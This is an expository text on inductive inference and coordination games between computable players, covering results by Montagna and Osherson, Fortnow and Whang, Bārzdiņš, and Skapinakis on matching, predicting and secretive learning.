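With list A, Sam could test his hypothesis by playing 0 once. If Sally's rule were "always 1", he would miss one round and learn only that she ignores a 0 played at that point. A partner that reacts to the second 0, or to a 0 after round 1,000, would still fit the record. He also could not go back and see what she would have done after a 1, because the game never restarts.

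Sam can run finitely many tests and still coordinate with Sally if she is on his list. Each test adds at most one miss, and he misses at most *n* times in all the other rounds together, however she responds to the tests. But against "always 1" every test is a miss, so he can't keep testing forever and still coordinate. Without a list, a single test can be ruinous, as it is with the *h*-players.

When the game has payoffs, a partner can also hurt a player who predicts it perfectly. Fortnow and Whang call a strategy *vengeful* if it may punish the other player forever for an early move. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) gives a small example with two players, Alice and Bob. The table shows Alice's payoff in each round.

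| | Bob plays 1 | Bob plays 2 | Bob plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice plays 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Bob follows one of two strategies. With the first, he plays 1 as long as Alice does, but switches to 3 forever if she ever plays 2. With the second, he plays 2 as long as Alice does, but switches to 3 forever if she ever plays 1. If Alice knew which strategy he was using, she could earn 2 in every round. But she can only learn this from his first move, after she has made her own, and whichever move she makes will limit her to 1 a round for good against one of the two strategies. The best she can do for both cases is to pick one of her two moves at random and stick to it, which gives her 1.5 a round on average.

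One remedy is to exclude such partners. In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, Gilboa and Samet consider opponents that are connected finite automata, machines with finitely many states in which some sequence of moves leads from any state to any other, so no early move can do permanent damage. They show that an unrestricted player has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every such opponent.

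Fortnow and Whang still allow vengeful opponents but change the standard of success by giving the player a *grace period* in which to learn about the opponent. A strategy is *eventually optimal* against an opponent if, for some number *k*, no strategy that makes the same first *k* moves earns a higher long-run average. It is *eventually dominant* over a class if it is eventually optimal against every opponent in the class, where *k* may differ between opponents. If Alice opens with 1 against the second Bob, she ends up earning 1 a round, but she is eventually optimal because no strategy with the same opening could earn more.

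Under this standard, Fortnow and Whang find one computable strategy that is eventually dominant over all finite automata, including vengeful ones. It first tries to steer the opponent into a group of states that the opponent can never leave and where every state can be reached from every other. No move can do permanent damage within that group, so the strategy then continues as Gilboa and Samet's does.

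With the grace period, a permanent loss of payoff doesn't count against Sam, but an unpredictable partner is no easier to predict. If a player opens with 0 against an *h*-player and then follows *h*, the two players' moves match in every later round. To be eventually optimal after the same opening, Sam has to do about as well, and no single computable strategy can do that against every *h*-player.

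The grace period can also be very long. Fortnow and Whang show this with opponents in the Prisoner's Dilemma that work like combination locks. In their version, a player earns at most 1 in a round when the opponent defects, and up to 4 when it cooperates. The lock defects until the player has made a particular sequence of moves, then cooperates for as long as the player defects. A lock with a 20-move sequence needs only 21 states. Whatever strategy the player follows, at least one 20-move sequence does not appear in its first 2²⁰ moves, so against the lock with that sequence it earns at most 1 a round for more than a million rounds.

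The same lock would be harmless in Matching Pennies. The player who wants a match can win whether the opponent plays heads or tails, so an opponent whose moves it can predict cannot punish it. Fortnow and Whang give a strategy that eventually wins every round against any finite automaton. The number of losses and the waiting time before this happens grow only polynomially with the number of states. The strategy repeats a test sequence, uses the responses to guess the opponent's current state, and builds up a winning continuation for each response. When a continuation fails, the same response must have come from two different states, so the strategy lengthens the test sequence to separate them. An automaton with 21 states has 210 pairs of states, which limits how often this can happen. Once a continuation has won for long enough, the strategy finds a repeating cycle of winning moves in it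 and plays that cycle forever.

Fortnow and Whang note that successful play requires inferring only enough of the automaton to find a winning cycle. For example, if the automaton is a lock that plays tails until it sees a secret sequence of twenty moves, a player can win every round by always playing tails. This won't open the lock unless the sequence is all tails.

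## Does being able to find a partner's program guarantee coordination?

Sam can match every *h*-player although no procedure can infer their programs. Conversely, being able to find partners' programs does not guarantee coordination with them. Proposition 39 in Montagna and Osherson's paper gives a class of partners whose programs are easy to find, but no total player can match all of them. This part of the paper considers only total coordinators, and a partial player can coordinate with the whole class. For a different identifiable class, no player, total or partial, can match every partner.

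### Partners that announce their own program

All programs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. A total player belongs to the class if, whatever its partner does, it plays 0 for the first *n* rounds and then plays 1, where *n* is the number of a program that computes the player's whole rule. If Sally is in the class and plays her first 1 in round 1,001, then program 1,000 computes her rule.

An identifier can easily find Sally's program here. It checks her responses to the empty history, 0, 00 and so on, counts the 0s before her first 1, and guesses that number from then on.

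Take any total player C. We want Sally to be a member of the class who plays 0 for *n* rounds, then 1, and then always the opposite of C's move. She can compute C's moves from C's program because they depend only on her own past moves. By Kleene's recursion theorem, some program carries out this plan with *n* equal to its own number. C always returns a move, so this program does too, and the player it computes is in the class. From round *n* + 2 on, C's move differs from Sally's in every round.

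In the table, C is Sam's old rule of opening with 0 and then repeating Sally's last move. We pretend that Sally's program is number 3, though a real program's number would be far larger.

| Round | Sally | Sam, repeating her last move | Match | Sam, running program 3 once she has announced it | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | yes |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | yes |
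| 4 | 1 | 0 | no | 0 | no |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | no | 0 | yes |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | no | 1 | yes |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | no | 0 | yes |

### Running the announced program

In the last two columns, Sam plays 0 until Sally first plays 1, and then he reads off *n*. In each later round, he runs program *n* on his own past moves, which is the history Sally sees, and plays the result. With each member of the class, his move differs from Sally's exactly once. This works even when Sally's moves depend on his, because program *n* computes her whole rule.

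Sam's new rule is only partial. If someone outside the class opened with *n* 0s and a 1, where program *n* runs forever on every history, Sam would start that program and never move again. This doesn't affect his games with members of the class, but it means that Proposition 39, which is about total coordinators, doesn't apply to him. The philosopher Gordon Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* describes a machine of the same kind for predicting sequences, which makes one mistake on each self-describing sequence and is also not total.

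Sam can become total by setting a time limit, but because he then always returns a move, Proposition 39 supplies a partner that defeats him. Suppose he gives program *n* a million steps in round 1, two million in round 2 and so on, and plays 0 if it hasn't answered in time. After the announcement, Sally's program computes Sam's move and returns the opposite. It can never finish within his limit, because Sam would then play its answer, and the answer would not be the opposite of his move. So Sam plays 0 and Sally plays 1 in every round.

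Her whole sequence is *n* 0s followed by 1s forever. Sam would have matched it by repeating her last move, but he is waiting for a very slow program to compute it.

Any other computable time limit fails in the same way. Zeugmann and Zilles prove Bārzdiņš and Freivalds's theorem that a total predictor can succeed on every sequence in a class exactly when one computable time limit works for the whole class, meaning that each sequence has some program that stays within the limit on all but finitely many inputs. The class of Proposition 39 has no such limit, because after the announcement a member can continue with any computable sequence.

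By Rice's theorem, no computable check can determine for every *n* whether program *n* always answers, so Sam can't use one to decide whether to run the program or play 0 forever.

No procedure can eventually confirm every program that computes a total player and never confirm any other program, even if it is allowed to run forever on the others. If such a procedure existed, we could run it on all programs in parallel and list each program once it was confirmed. This would give us a computable list of every total player, which the diagonal construction rules out. In this respect, it is harder to find out whether a program always answers than whether it answers after one given history. We can confirm a single answer by waiting for it, but a program that has answered after the first million histories may still run forever on the next one.

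### A partner for every total player

Montagna and Osherson's Proposition 8 and Corollary 12 use a simpler class of partners to show that some partial player succeeds where every total player fails. The class contains a partner for each program *n* that computes a total player. That partner plays 1 for *n* rounds, then 0 once, and then always the opposite of what program *n* would play against it.

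If Sam is total, some program computes his rule, say program 500. Partner 500 is then in the class, and Sam does not coordinate with her in any round after her announcement. So no total player coordinates with the whole class.

A partial player, D, can do so with one miss per partner. It plays 1 until the first 0 arrives, reads *n*, runs program *n* on its partner's past moves, and plays the opposite of the result. D has a program too, say number *d*, but the class contains no partner *d* that could defeat it, because D is not total. After a history of *d* 1s and a 0, D reads *d* and runs program *d* on that history. Program *d* is D's own program, so it reads *d* and runs program *d* on the same history again, and so on forever, without ever returning a move.

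This class is also identifiable. Once an identifier has read *n*, it can write the program "play 1 for *n* rounds, then 0, then the opposite of program *n*" and keep it. So this class gives the same separation as Proposition 39. The proof doesn't need the recursion theorem, because each partner announces the number of the program she opposes instead of her own.

### Predicting the next move

If Sally is blind, coordinating with her amounts to predicting the next digit of a fixed sequence from the digits so far, with finitely many mistakes. Researchers in inductive inference call this next-value prediction. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, sets out three versions of it, which differ in when the predictor has to answer:

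- The predictor is total, so it answers after every string of digits.
- The predictor may be partial, but it answers at every stage on each sequence that it has to predict.
- The predictor may be partial, and it may also fail to answer finitely often on a sequence that it has to predict.

Bārzdiņš and Podnieks showed that each relaxation allows some new classes. A partial player in the coordination game must meet the middle standard, because play stalls the first time the player fails to answer.

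Under the most lenient standard, being able to find a program is always enough for prediction. If an identifier succeeds on a class of sequences, a predictor can run the identifier's latest guess to get the next digit. While the guess is wrong, the prediction may be wrong or may never come, but this happens only finitely often. Once the identifier has settled on a correct program, every prediction is right. Sam can't use this method in general, because if he runs a wrong guess that never outputs a digit, he never reaches the round in which the identifier would have corrected it.

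Zeugmann and Zilles prove Gold's theorem that any identifier can be replaced by a total one that identifies everything the original does. After *n* facts, the new identifier runs the old one for *n* steps on each shorter stretch of the data. It then outputs the guess from the longest stretch on which the old one finished, or some fixed program if the old one finished on none. The guesses may come late, but they settle on the same program. An identifier can repeat an old guess until a new one is ready, whereas Sam has to commit himself to a move.

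The machine that reads a program number from the opening digits works only if it uses the same numbering as the sequences. In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot raises the worry that partial predictors owe their advantage to this kind of coding trick, and answers it with a machine of Podnieks's that doesn't need the program number to be announced. After *n* digits, Podnieks's machine runs all programs with numbers up to log₂ *n* in parallel until one of them returns all *n* digits correctly and also returns a next digit, which the machine uses as its prediction. If program *N* computes the sequence, the machine always makes a prediction once it has seen 2^*N* digits. It never again uses a program that has made a wrong prediction, so it makes only about 20 wrong predictions in the first million digits.

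The machine's share of failures therefore shrinks to zero on every computable sequence. But for any total predictor, the diagonal construction gives a computable sequence whose every digit the predictor gets wrong. Partial predictors therefore have an advantage. Podnieks's machine would still be a poor partner for Sally, because it may run forever at some point before it has seen 2^*N* digits.

### A class that defeats partial players too

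Montagna and Osherson also mention a reviewer's alternative proof of their separation, which uses blind players and draws on a 1975 paper by Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum. The best-known example from that paper, the class of self-describing sequences, doesn't settle the question for partial players either, because the machine in *Mechanical Turkeys* predicts all of these sequences without stalling.

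We need a class in which an announcement can turn out to be false. Zeugmann and Zilles describe one in their proof of a theorem by Bārzdiņš and Wiehagen about functions whose values can be any whole number. Each function in the class has a last value above 1, which is the number of a program for the whole function. Earlier values above 1 may be misleading.

Sally can only play 0 and 1, but she can announce a larger number by playing that many 1s in a row. A single 1 doesn't count as an announcement, so the programs are numbered from 2 upwards. A total blind player is in the class if its moves contain a last run of two or more 1s and the length of that run is the number of a program that computes the player.

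Suppose Sally plays 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 and then 0s forever. She announces program 3 with the run of three 1s, then program 2 with the run of two 1s, which replaces program 3. The single 1 changes nothing. Sally is in the class if program 2 computes her rule.

The class is identifiable. The identifier reads Sally's moves from her responses to the empty history, 0, 00 and so on, and always guesses the length of the latest completed run of two or more 1s. It may be wrong many times, but once the last such run is complete, every later guess is correct.

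Yet no computable player coordinates with the whole class, even if it is allowed to be partial. Suppose some player C did.

1. C would have to be total. Take any finite string *s*. By the recursion theorem, some member of the class plays *s*, then 0, then as many 1s as its own program number, and then 0s forever. When C plays against this member, the history *s* occurs, so C must return a move after it or play would stall. Since *s* can be any string, C returns a move after every history.
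2. Some member of the class would then defeat C. By the recursion theorem again, a program can play as many 1s as its own number, then 0, and then alternate between the opposite of C's move in one round and 0 in the next. It always returns a move because C does. The 0s keep any later 1s apart, so the opening run remains the last announcement, and it is true. The player is therefore in the class, but C misses at least every other round from then on.

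This contradicts the assumption that C coordinates with every member. So being able to find the partner's program doesn't guarantee coordination, whether or not we restrict coordinators to total players.

A partial player that runs the latest announced program can fail to coordinate. Suppose Sam plays this way and Sally's first run has seven 1s, announcing program 7. That program never returns an answer, although Sally would announce a correct one later. The identifier guesses program 7 without running it and drops that guess after her next run. Sam runs program 7 and never moves again, so the next run never comes. In the class of Proposition 39, he could trust the announcement because Sally made only one and it was always correct.

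### Guesses that fit the data

An identifier is *consistent* if its every guess reproduces all the data received so far. In Zeugmann and Zilles's presentation of the Bārzdiņš–Wiehagen theorem, some identifiable classes have no consistent identifier, not even one that is allowed to run forever on data that no member of the class could produce.

A guess that contradicts the data is certainly wrong, but an identifier can't always tell when this has happened, because the guessed program may still be running on an input whose answer the identifier already knows. If the identifier must find a program that fits the data, it can end up changing its guess forever.

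The proof has the same two steps as the argument about C. Every finite string begins some member of the class, so a consistent identifier would have to guess a program that fits, whatever string it has seen. No single program fits both *s* followed by 0 and *s* followed by 1, so the identifier's guesses after these two strings differ, and at least one of them also differs from its guess after *s*. We can therefore always choose a next value that makes the identifier change its guess. The recursion theorem lets us do this so that the resulting function belongs to the class, and the identifier never settles on a program for it.

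Sam cannot coordinate with a class of blind partners that has no consistent identifier. If he could, the observer could write a program for the path and rewrite it after each miss. That program would always fit the record and would eventually be correct, so the observer would be a consistent identifier for the class.

Conversely, Sam can use an identifier to predict a blind partner if it returns a fitting guess after every finite string, including strings that no member of the class would produce. In each round, he computes what the identifier would guess if Sally's next move were 0 and if it were 1. At most one of these moves leaves the current guess unchanged, because the same program can't fit both. He plays that move, or 0 if there is none. Once the identifier has settled on a program, Sally's actual next move always leaves the guess unchanged, so Sam always matches her.

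The same method works for partners that react. Zeugmann and Zilles report that a class of functions with values 0 and 1 has an identifier that fits all possible data exactly when the class lies within a computable list of total functions. A player is a function from histories to 0 or 1, so any class of players with such an identifier lies within a computable list of total players. Sam can coordinate with the whole class by working through that list.

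Bārzdiņš found that the same effect follows if the identifier guesses only programs that compute total functions, whatever the data. The identifier for the class in Proposition 39 meets neither condition. After a thousand 0s and a 1, it guesses program 1,000 even if that program never produces an output or would have played different moves.

### How the two separations differ

The separation in Proposition 43 holds whether or not we allow partial players, because Sam always plays 1 there, and that rule is total. For the opposite separation, Montagna and Osherson's class is enough only against total coordinators, and we need misleading announcements to defeat partial coordinators.

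The two directions also need different kinds of partner. Every learnable class of blind players is identifiable, so the *h*-players have to react to Sam's opening move. The partners in this section can all be blind, in which case no part of their rules is hidden off the path of play, and no move of Sam's can make them harder to match. If he could watch without playing, he would eventually settle on a correct program for each of them. He fails because he has to move in every round, even when he can't tell whether the program he is running will ever output a move.

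## How do coordinators that always return a move compare with one another?

A total player never stalls, but it can't coordinate with every total partner. Montagna and Osherson's Proposition 15 shows that for any two different total players, some total partner coordinates with the first and not with the second. Sam therefore can't find a best total rule, or change his own so that it gains partners without losing any.

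### Every change of rule loses partners

Let S and T be two different total players, and pick any history after which they make different moves. We can build Sally as follows:

1. She plays the moves of that history and then a 0, whatever her partner does.
2. She checks how her partner responded to the history.
3. If the response was S's, she plays S's next move in every later round. If not, she plays the opposite of T's next move in every later round.

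Sally can compute these moves from her own past moves, and she always returns a move because S and T always do. Against S she can miss only before step 3, but against T she misses every round from step 3 on.

For example, suppose S always plays 0, while T plays 0 first and then repeats its partner's last move. S and T differ after the history 1, so Sally plays 1 and then 0.

| Round | Sally | "Always 0" | Match | Sally | Repeater | Match |
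|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no | 1 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 1 | no |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | yes | 1 | 0 | no |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 1 | no |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | yes | 1 | 0 | no |

If we swap S and T, the same construction gives a partner that coordinates with the repeater but not with "always 0". So neither player's set of partners contains the other's, and no total player can strictly improve on another (Corollary 16).

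If Sam changes his response to even one history, he loses infinitely many partners, because Sally can play any finite string of extra moves before she starts step 3. He also gains infinitely many. So we can't rank total coordinators by which partners they cover, and anyone who prefers one has to decide which partners matter more.

Partial players can't improve on a total player S either. For any finite string *s*, some blind partner plays *s* and then always makes the move that S would make next. S coordinates with all these partners. Any player that coordinates with all of S's partners must therefore return a move after every *s*, so it is total and Proposition 15 applies. The partial player of Corollary 12 can handle a class that no total player can, but it must fail with some of the partners that S coordinates with.

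### Blind partners

In this proof, a single move by the coordinator decides how the partner plays from then on. Blind partners can't react this way, and if we consider only blind partners, every coordinator can be strictly improved (Propositions 34 to 36).

For example, the majority player, which plays its partner's more frequent move, never matches the blind player that alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. We can repair the majority player by having it play the next move of the alternation as long as its partner's moves fit that pattern. The repaired player matches the alternating partner in every round. Any other blind partner eventually breaks the pattern, and from then on the repaired player makes the same moves as the original. The change therefore affects only finitely many rounds against such a partner, so the repaired player still coordinates with every blind partner that the original did.

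The diagonal construction shows that no computable player coordinates with all blind partners (Corollary 32), so the same repair works for every computable player, including the repaired one. In the example, the repaired player fails to coordinate with the blind partner that plays 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

Proposition 15 implies that the repaired majority player must fail to coordinate with some reactive partners that the original learns to coordinate with. The original opens with 0 and the repaired version opens with 1. One such partner opens with 1. It then keeps playing 1 if the other player opened with 0, and otherwise plays the opposite of the repaired player's next move. The original misses once against this partner, while the repaired player misses in every round from the second on.

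Sam can merge two total coordinators if his partners are blind. In each round, he counts how often each coordinator would have missed on the partner's moves so far, and he follows the one with fewer misses. If only one coordinates with the partner, the other keeps missing, and Sam eventually follows the right one for good. If both do, it doesn't matter in the long run which one he follows.

This method fails with partners that react, because they have been responding to Sam, not to the coordinator he is evaluating. For example, it can't merge "always 1" and "always 0" into a player that handles both the *h*-players and their mirror images.

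### Partners with a short memory

Montagna and Osherson also study players with *n*-round memory, whose moves depend only on their partner's last *n* moves. Such players can react to a move, but its effect on their play can't last more than *n* rounds unless their partner's later moves prolong it.

For each *n*, there are only finitely many players with *n*-round memory. A player with two-round memory needs a response to each of seven histories: the empty one, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. That gives 2⁷ = 128 possible rules. If Sam follows the majority of the rules that still fit, he misses at most seven times against any of the 128. We can also put the players for every *n* on one computable list, so a single total player can coordinate with every partner that has a limited memory by working through this list.

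Sam needs unlimited memory for this. Suppose he has only *n*-round memory, and Sally responds to every history of his moves with the opposite of what he would play if she had made those moves. She then has *n*-round memory too. If they ever matched in *n* rounds in a row, each would have seen the same last *n* moves, and they would miss in the next round, so they miss at least once in every *n* + 1 rounds.

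The argument depends on memory being limited. With unlimited memory, an early miss could leave Sam and Sally with different histories forever, and two players who would respond in opposite ways to the same history can make the same move when their histories differ.

### Two camps

In Proposition 15, a coordinator fails with only some of its rival's partners. Montagna and Osherson's Proposition 17 proves a much sharper split between two infinite sets of players. Any two members of the same set coordinate, but a player that coordinates with all members of one set coordinates with no member of the other.

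One can build such camps by starting with "always 0" in the first and "always 1" in the second. New members join to punish outsiders that get along with both sides. Suppose some total outsider P coordinates with Z, a member of the 0-camp. We then add a player A to the 1-camp with these instructions:

- For the first *N* rounds, make the moves that Z makes against P.
- After that, play the opposite of P's next move as long as the partner has always moved as P would.
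- If the partner has made any move that P would not have made, play 1 forever after the first *N* rounds.

P always moves as P would, so A fails to coordinate with P in every round after the opening. P therefore no longer coordinates with all of the 1-camp. New members of the 0-camp follow the same plan, with 0 in place of 1.

Members of opposite camps never coordinate. From some point on, a member of the 1-camp either always plays 1 or always misses its partner, and a member of the 0-camp either always plays 0 or always misses its partner. If both settle on their camp's move, one plays 1 and the other plays 0, so they miss each other in every round from then on.

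A must also coordinate with the existing members of its own camp. Since P coordinates with Z, Z cannot be opposing P, so both end up playing 0. An existing member M of the 1-camp would eventually play 1 in response to the same moves by Z, either because it has settled on 1 or because it is opposing Z's 0s. M and P therefore respond differently at some point. If *N* is large enough, this difference appears during A's opening, and A then plays 1 forever.

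M will do the same unless A's moves are exactly the ones that M keeps opposing. M keeps opposing only one infinite sequence of moves, and changing *N* changes A's sequence. The camp has only finitely many members at this stage, so some *N* works for all of them.

We repeat this for every outsider, alternating between the camps and using longer and longer openings. If an outsider is partial and would stall while A is opposing it, A can switch to 1 at that point, because the outsider fails anyway. No program could choose the members this way, because it would have to determine which players coordinate, but each member is a total computable player.

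Each camp is a learnable class because any member coordinates with the whole camp. But a player that coordinates with all of one camp can't coordinate with anyone in the other. This is much more restrictive than the case of the *h*-players and their mirror images, where "always 1" coordinates with all the *h*-players and also with some mirror images, such as the one whose *h* consists only of 1s.

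### Every total coordinator works through a list

Total coordinators have very different partners, but enumeration gives all of them a common form, which *On Learning to Coordinate* calls a normal form.

An enumeration can reproduce any total player C by using the list we used for blind partners. For every finite string *s*, that list contains the program "output *s*, then keep running C on the output so far". If Sam puts the shorter strings first and always follows the first program that fits his partner's past moves, he makes the same moves as C, even against partners that react.

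To see this, take a history of *n* moves. The history is a string on the list, so the first program that fits has a string of at most *n* moves. This string must be the beginning of the history. The program produces the rest of the history by running C, so its next output is C's response to the whole history.

Searching the list can be slow. In round 31, a naive search may have to go through all of the more than two billion strings of 30 moves or fewer, even if C responds quickly. A better search would skip most of them, but a normal form can still be infeasibly slow. If a normal form keeps exactly the same partners, Proposition 15 implies that it makes the same move as the original after every history, so the two can differ only in how they compute that move.

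### The same competence up to isomorphism

A coordinator's *competence* is the set of partners with which it coordinates. *On Learning to Coordinate* proves that any two total coordinators have the same competence up to isomorphism. For computable coordinators, it also gives a fully effective version in terms of program numbers.

We can build such a correspondence by translating Sam's partners into partners of "always 0". Say Sam is the repeater, and Sally plays 1 until he has played 1 twice and then plays 0 forever. They miss in rounds 1 and 4. Sally's translation plays 1, 0, 0, 1 and then 0 forever against "always 0", so it misses in the same rounds.

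The translation must also respond to every other history, which it does by running an imaginary game between Sally and Sam. In each round, it plays 0 if Sally's next move matches the move Sam's rule prescribes for him, and 1 otherwise. The imaginary Sam follows his rule in that round if the translation's real partner plays 0, and makes the opposite move if the partner plays 1.

We can also translate back. In each round, we give the translated player a history with a 0 for every earlier round in which the actual partner followed Sam's rule and a 1 for the rest. If the translated player would play 0, we play the move Sam's rule prescribes, and if it would play 1, we play the opposite move. This recovers Sally's response to every history, so every total player has exactly one translation and is the translation of exactly one player.

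Sally coordinates with Sam exactly when her translation coordinates with "always 0". The same holds for any total player in Sam's place, so we can pair up the partners of any two total coordinators by translating through "always 0". In this sense, the competence of a player that searches a long list of hypotheses is no larger than that of one that ignores its partner.

But the correspondence doesn't show that two coordinators are equally useful, because it can pair a simple partner with a complicated one. It also doesn't rule out that one coordinator strictly improves on the other. The even numbers correspond one-to-one with all the whole numbers, although they are only some of them. Similarly, the translation turns blind players into blind players, so the blind partners of the majority player correspond one-to-one with those of its repaired version, even though the repaired version has one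 more. We need Proposition 15 to rule out strict improvement when partners can react.

The 2005 journal version of *On Learning to Coordinate* also uses topology and descriptive set theory, which classifies sets by how complicated their definitions are, to study the competence of total coordinators. One fact about competence that can be stated topologically is that Sally's responses to finitely many histories never settle whether she coordinates with Sam. Two players could respond identically to all histories of up to a million moves, yet only one would coordinate with Sam if she played his next move in every later round and the other always played the opposite.

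### What coin flips add

All the coordinators described so far are deterministic. *On Learning to Coordinate* shows that a coordinator with a bounded number of coin flips can learn more than any deterministic one.

A variation on the *h*-players shows the advantage. Suppose Sally plays 0 for ten rounds while she watches Sam's opening. If Sam plays the one opening she refuses, out of 1,024 possible ten-move openings, she follows a computable sequence *h* from round 11 on. After any other opening, she plays 1 forever. The class contains a player like her for every choice of refused opening and computable *h*.

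No deterministic computable player coordinates with every member of this class. Such a player always opens the same way against ten 0s, some members refuse that opening, and the diagonal construction gives an *h* with which one of those members defeats the player. But if Sam chooses each of his first ten moves by flipping a coin and then always plays 1, he coordinates with any given member with probability 1,023/1,024. Sally can't exploit his rule, because the opening she refuses is fixed before he flips the coin.

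In this example, a team of two deterministic players would do as well as the player who flips a coin, if only one of the two has to succeed. They could use different openings, and Sally refuses only one. For identification, Pitt's theorem shows that identifiers that succeed with probability 1/*n* are exactly as powerful as teams of *n*. *On Learning to Coordinate* proves, however, that teams of deterministic coordinators do not characterise the power of probabilistic ones.

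The exchange fails for a class in which each Sally refuses half of the openings, with a member for every set of 512 refused openings and every *h*. Sam still coordinates with each member with probability 1/2 by flipping his ten coins, so a team of two would be enough if Pitt's theorem held for coordination.

For any team of 512 coordinators, there is a Sally with whom every member fails. The members use at most 512 different openings against ten 0s, so some Sally refuses all of them. We choose her *h* so that she plays the opposite of the first member's move in round 11, the opposite of the second member's in round 12, and so on, returning to the first member after the last. Any member that stalls has already failed, so we leave it out of the rotation. The others all miss infinitely often.

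A team of 513 members with different openings would succeed, because Sally accepts at least one of those openings. If Sam uses eleven coin flips and Sally refuses half of the 2,048 openings, Sam's chance is still 1/2, but the team needs 1,025 members. So no fixed team size can replace every coordinator that succeeds with probability 1/2, even though each one uses only a bounded number of coin flips.

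## What happens when players must state programs for each other's behaviour?

In the games so far, Sam's hypotheses about Sally were private, and she saw only his 0s and 1s. Case and Kötzing (2012), in *Learning secrets interactively. Dynamic modeling in inductive inference*, studied a game in which the hypotheses are the moves. In every round, Sam and Sally each name a program to predict everything the other plays, and each sees the programs the other has named. Skapinakis (2024), in *Secretive interaction*, extended the model to any number of players.

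### The game

We number all programs, so a move is now a whole number that stands for a program. In round 0, both players play 0 by convention. From round 1 on, each player chooses its move based on the partner's earlier moves. All players in this model are total.

Sam's guess is correct if, for every *x*, the program he names returns Sally's move in round *x* of this game. Like the observer's program for the path of play, it doesn't have to compute her whole rule.

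For example, suppose Sally plays 0, then 5 on every later move. Sam guesses correctly if he names any program that returns 0 on input 0 and 5 on every other input. Sally's guess, program 5, is correct only if it happens to return Sam's moves. So Sam can predict Sally without her predicting him, whereas coordination is always mutual.

Skapinakis uses three standards of success. Under each of them, all of Sam's guesses must be correct from some round on. They differ in how much he may still change his guess:

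- He may keep naming new programs forever.
- He may keep switching, but only among finitely many programs.
- He must settle on one program.

Below, "Sam predicts Sally" means that he meets at least the first standard.

Ordinarily, an identifier that swaps one correct program for another changes only its own output. In this game, Sam's move is the program's number, so such a swap changes the sequence that Sally is trying to predict.

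### Predicting one known partner

For every Sally, there is a Sam who predicts her, even though his guess can change what she does. Suppose she always adds 1 to his last move. If he names program 40 in every round, she plays 0, 1, and then 41 in every later round. If he names program 70 instead, she plays 0, 1, and then 71 in every later round. He needs a program that returns the moves she makes when he names that program.

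By the recursion theorem, we can write a program that uses its own number, *c*. On input *x*, it simulates the game up to round *x*, with Sam playing *c* in every round after the opening, and returns Sally's move in round *x*. The simulation always ends because Sally's rule is total. If Sam then plays *c* in every round of the real game, the simulation is accurate. In the table, we assume for illustration that *c* is 40.

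| Round | Sam | Sally | Program 40 returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 40 | 41 | 41 |
| 3 | 40 | 41 | 41 |

Sam meets even the strictest standard, since he never changes his guess.

Skapinakis extends this to larger groups by proving that we can add any number of new players to any finite group of total players so that each new player predicts everyone else, including the other new players. Each move encodes a list of programs, one for each other player, and each new player names the same list in every round. The new players' programs have to refer to one another, so the proof uses Raymond Smullyan's version of the recursion theorem, which covers several programs at once.

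In the smallest case, program *c* returns 0 and then *d* forever, while program *d* returns 0 and then *c* forever. If Sam always names *c* and Sally always names *d*, they predict each other perfectly, though each is blind to the other's moves.

Sam hasn't learned much about Sally in the ordinary sense, because we chose her first and then put her code into his program. The same program would usually be wrong about a different partner. The theorem corresponds to the fact that every total player coordinates with a copy of itself.

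### Predicting a whole class

To predict many different partners, Sam has to get his information from the game. This is easy if every partner announces its own code. Suppose that in round 1 Sally plays the number *e* of a program that computes her whole rule, which can prescribe any moves after that. From round 2 on, Sam names the program "simulate the game between Sam and program *e* up to round *x*, and return program *e*'s move". The same strategy works for Sam with every partner that announces its own code in round 1.

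This Sam is total because he writes down the announced program without running it. In the matching game, he had to run the program to find his next move, and no total player could match all the announcing partners of Proposition 39.

Another easy class consists of the blind partners that play only 0s from some round on, since Sam can always guess that only 0s will follow.

But no player predicts every partner in both classes. Sam's moves don't affect blind partners, so predicting them amounts to identifying their sequences with guesses that may keep changing. As Montagna and Osherson had already noted, the result then follows from Bārzdiņš's theorem that no procedure identifies both the self-describing sequences and those that end in 0s. For example, if Sam trusts every announcement, Sam can fail with a partner that ends in 0s, because its opening number may be unrelated to its rule.

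### Predicting a partner without being predicted

Case and Kötzing also asked when a player can predict its partner without the partner predicting it back. Skapinakis calls this secretive learning.

Some players are secretive with every partner they predict. For example, suppose Sam predicts Sally only while she keeps naming the same version of the program "always return 0". If she names anything else, he switches permanently to a program that never returns an answer. Padding gives infinitely many versions of "always return 0", so Sam predicts infinitely many partners. None of them predicts him, because his moves are not all 0.

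But there is also a Sally whom no one can predict secretly. In a simplified version of Skapinakis's construction, she responds to Sam's last move *a* by naming a program T(*a*). On input *x*, T(*a*) runs program *a* on input *x* + 1. If the result is the number of a program of the form T(*b*), T(*a*) returns *b*.

| Round | Sam | Sally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | *a*₁ | T(0) |
| 2 | *a*₂ | T(*a*₁) |
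| 3 | *a*₃ | T(*a*₂) |

Sally's moves are Sam's moves one round late, written in another form. A correct program for her must return T(*a*₂) on input 3, and anyone can recover *a*₂ from that value. So if program *a* predicts Sally correctly, T(*a*) predicts Sam correctly. Once all of Sam's guesses are correct, all of Sally's are correct from the next round on.

This Sally works against every total player and doesn't need anyone's code, unlike the Sam who predicted one known partner. She only has to remember her partner's last move. She is total because she never runs the programs she names. But she cannot predict partners that don't predict her.

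Sally can even publish her own code. Skapinakis constructs a self-announcing player whom no one can predict secretly. In our version, Sally plays the number of her own program in round 1 and continues with T(*a*) from round 2. Her announcement doesn't encode Sam's opening move, which everyone knows is 0, so her programs must treat input 0 separately. Sam can use the announcement to predict her, but she will still predict him.

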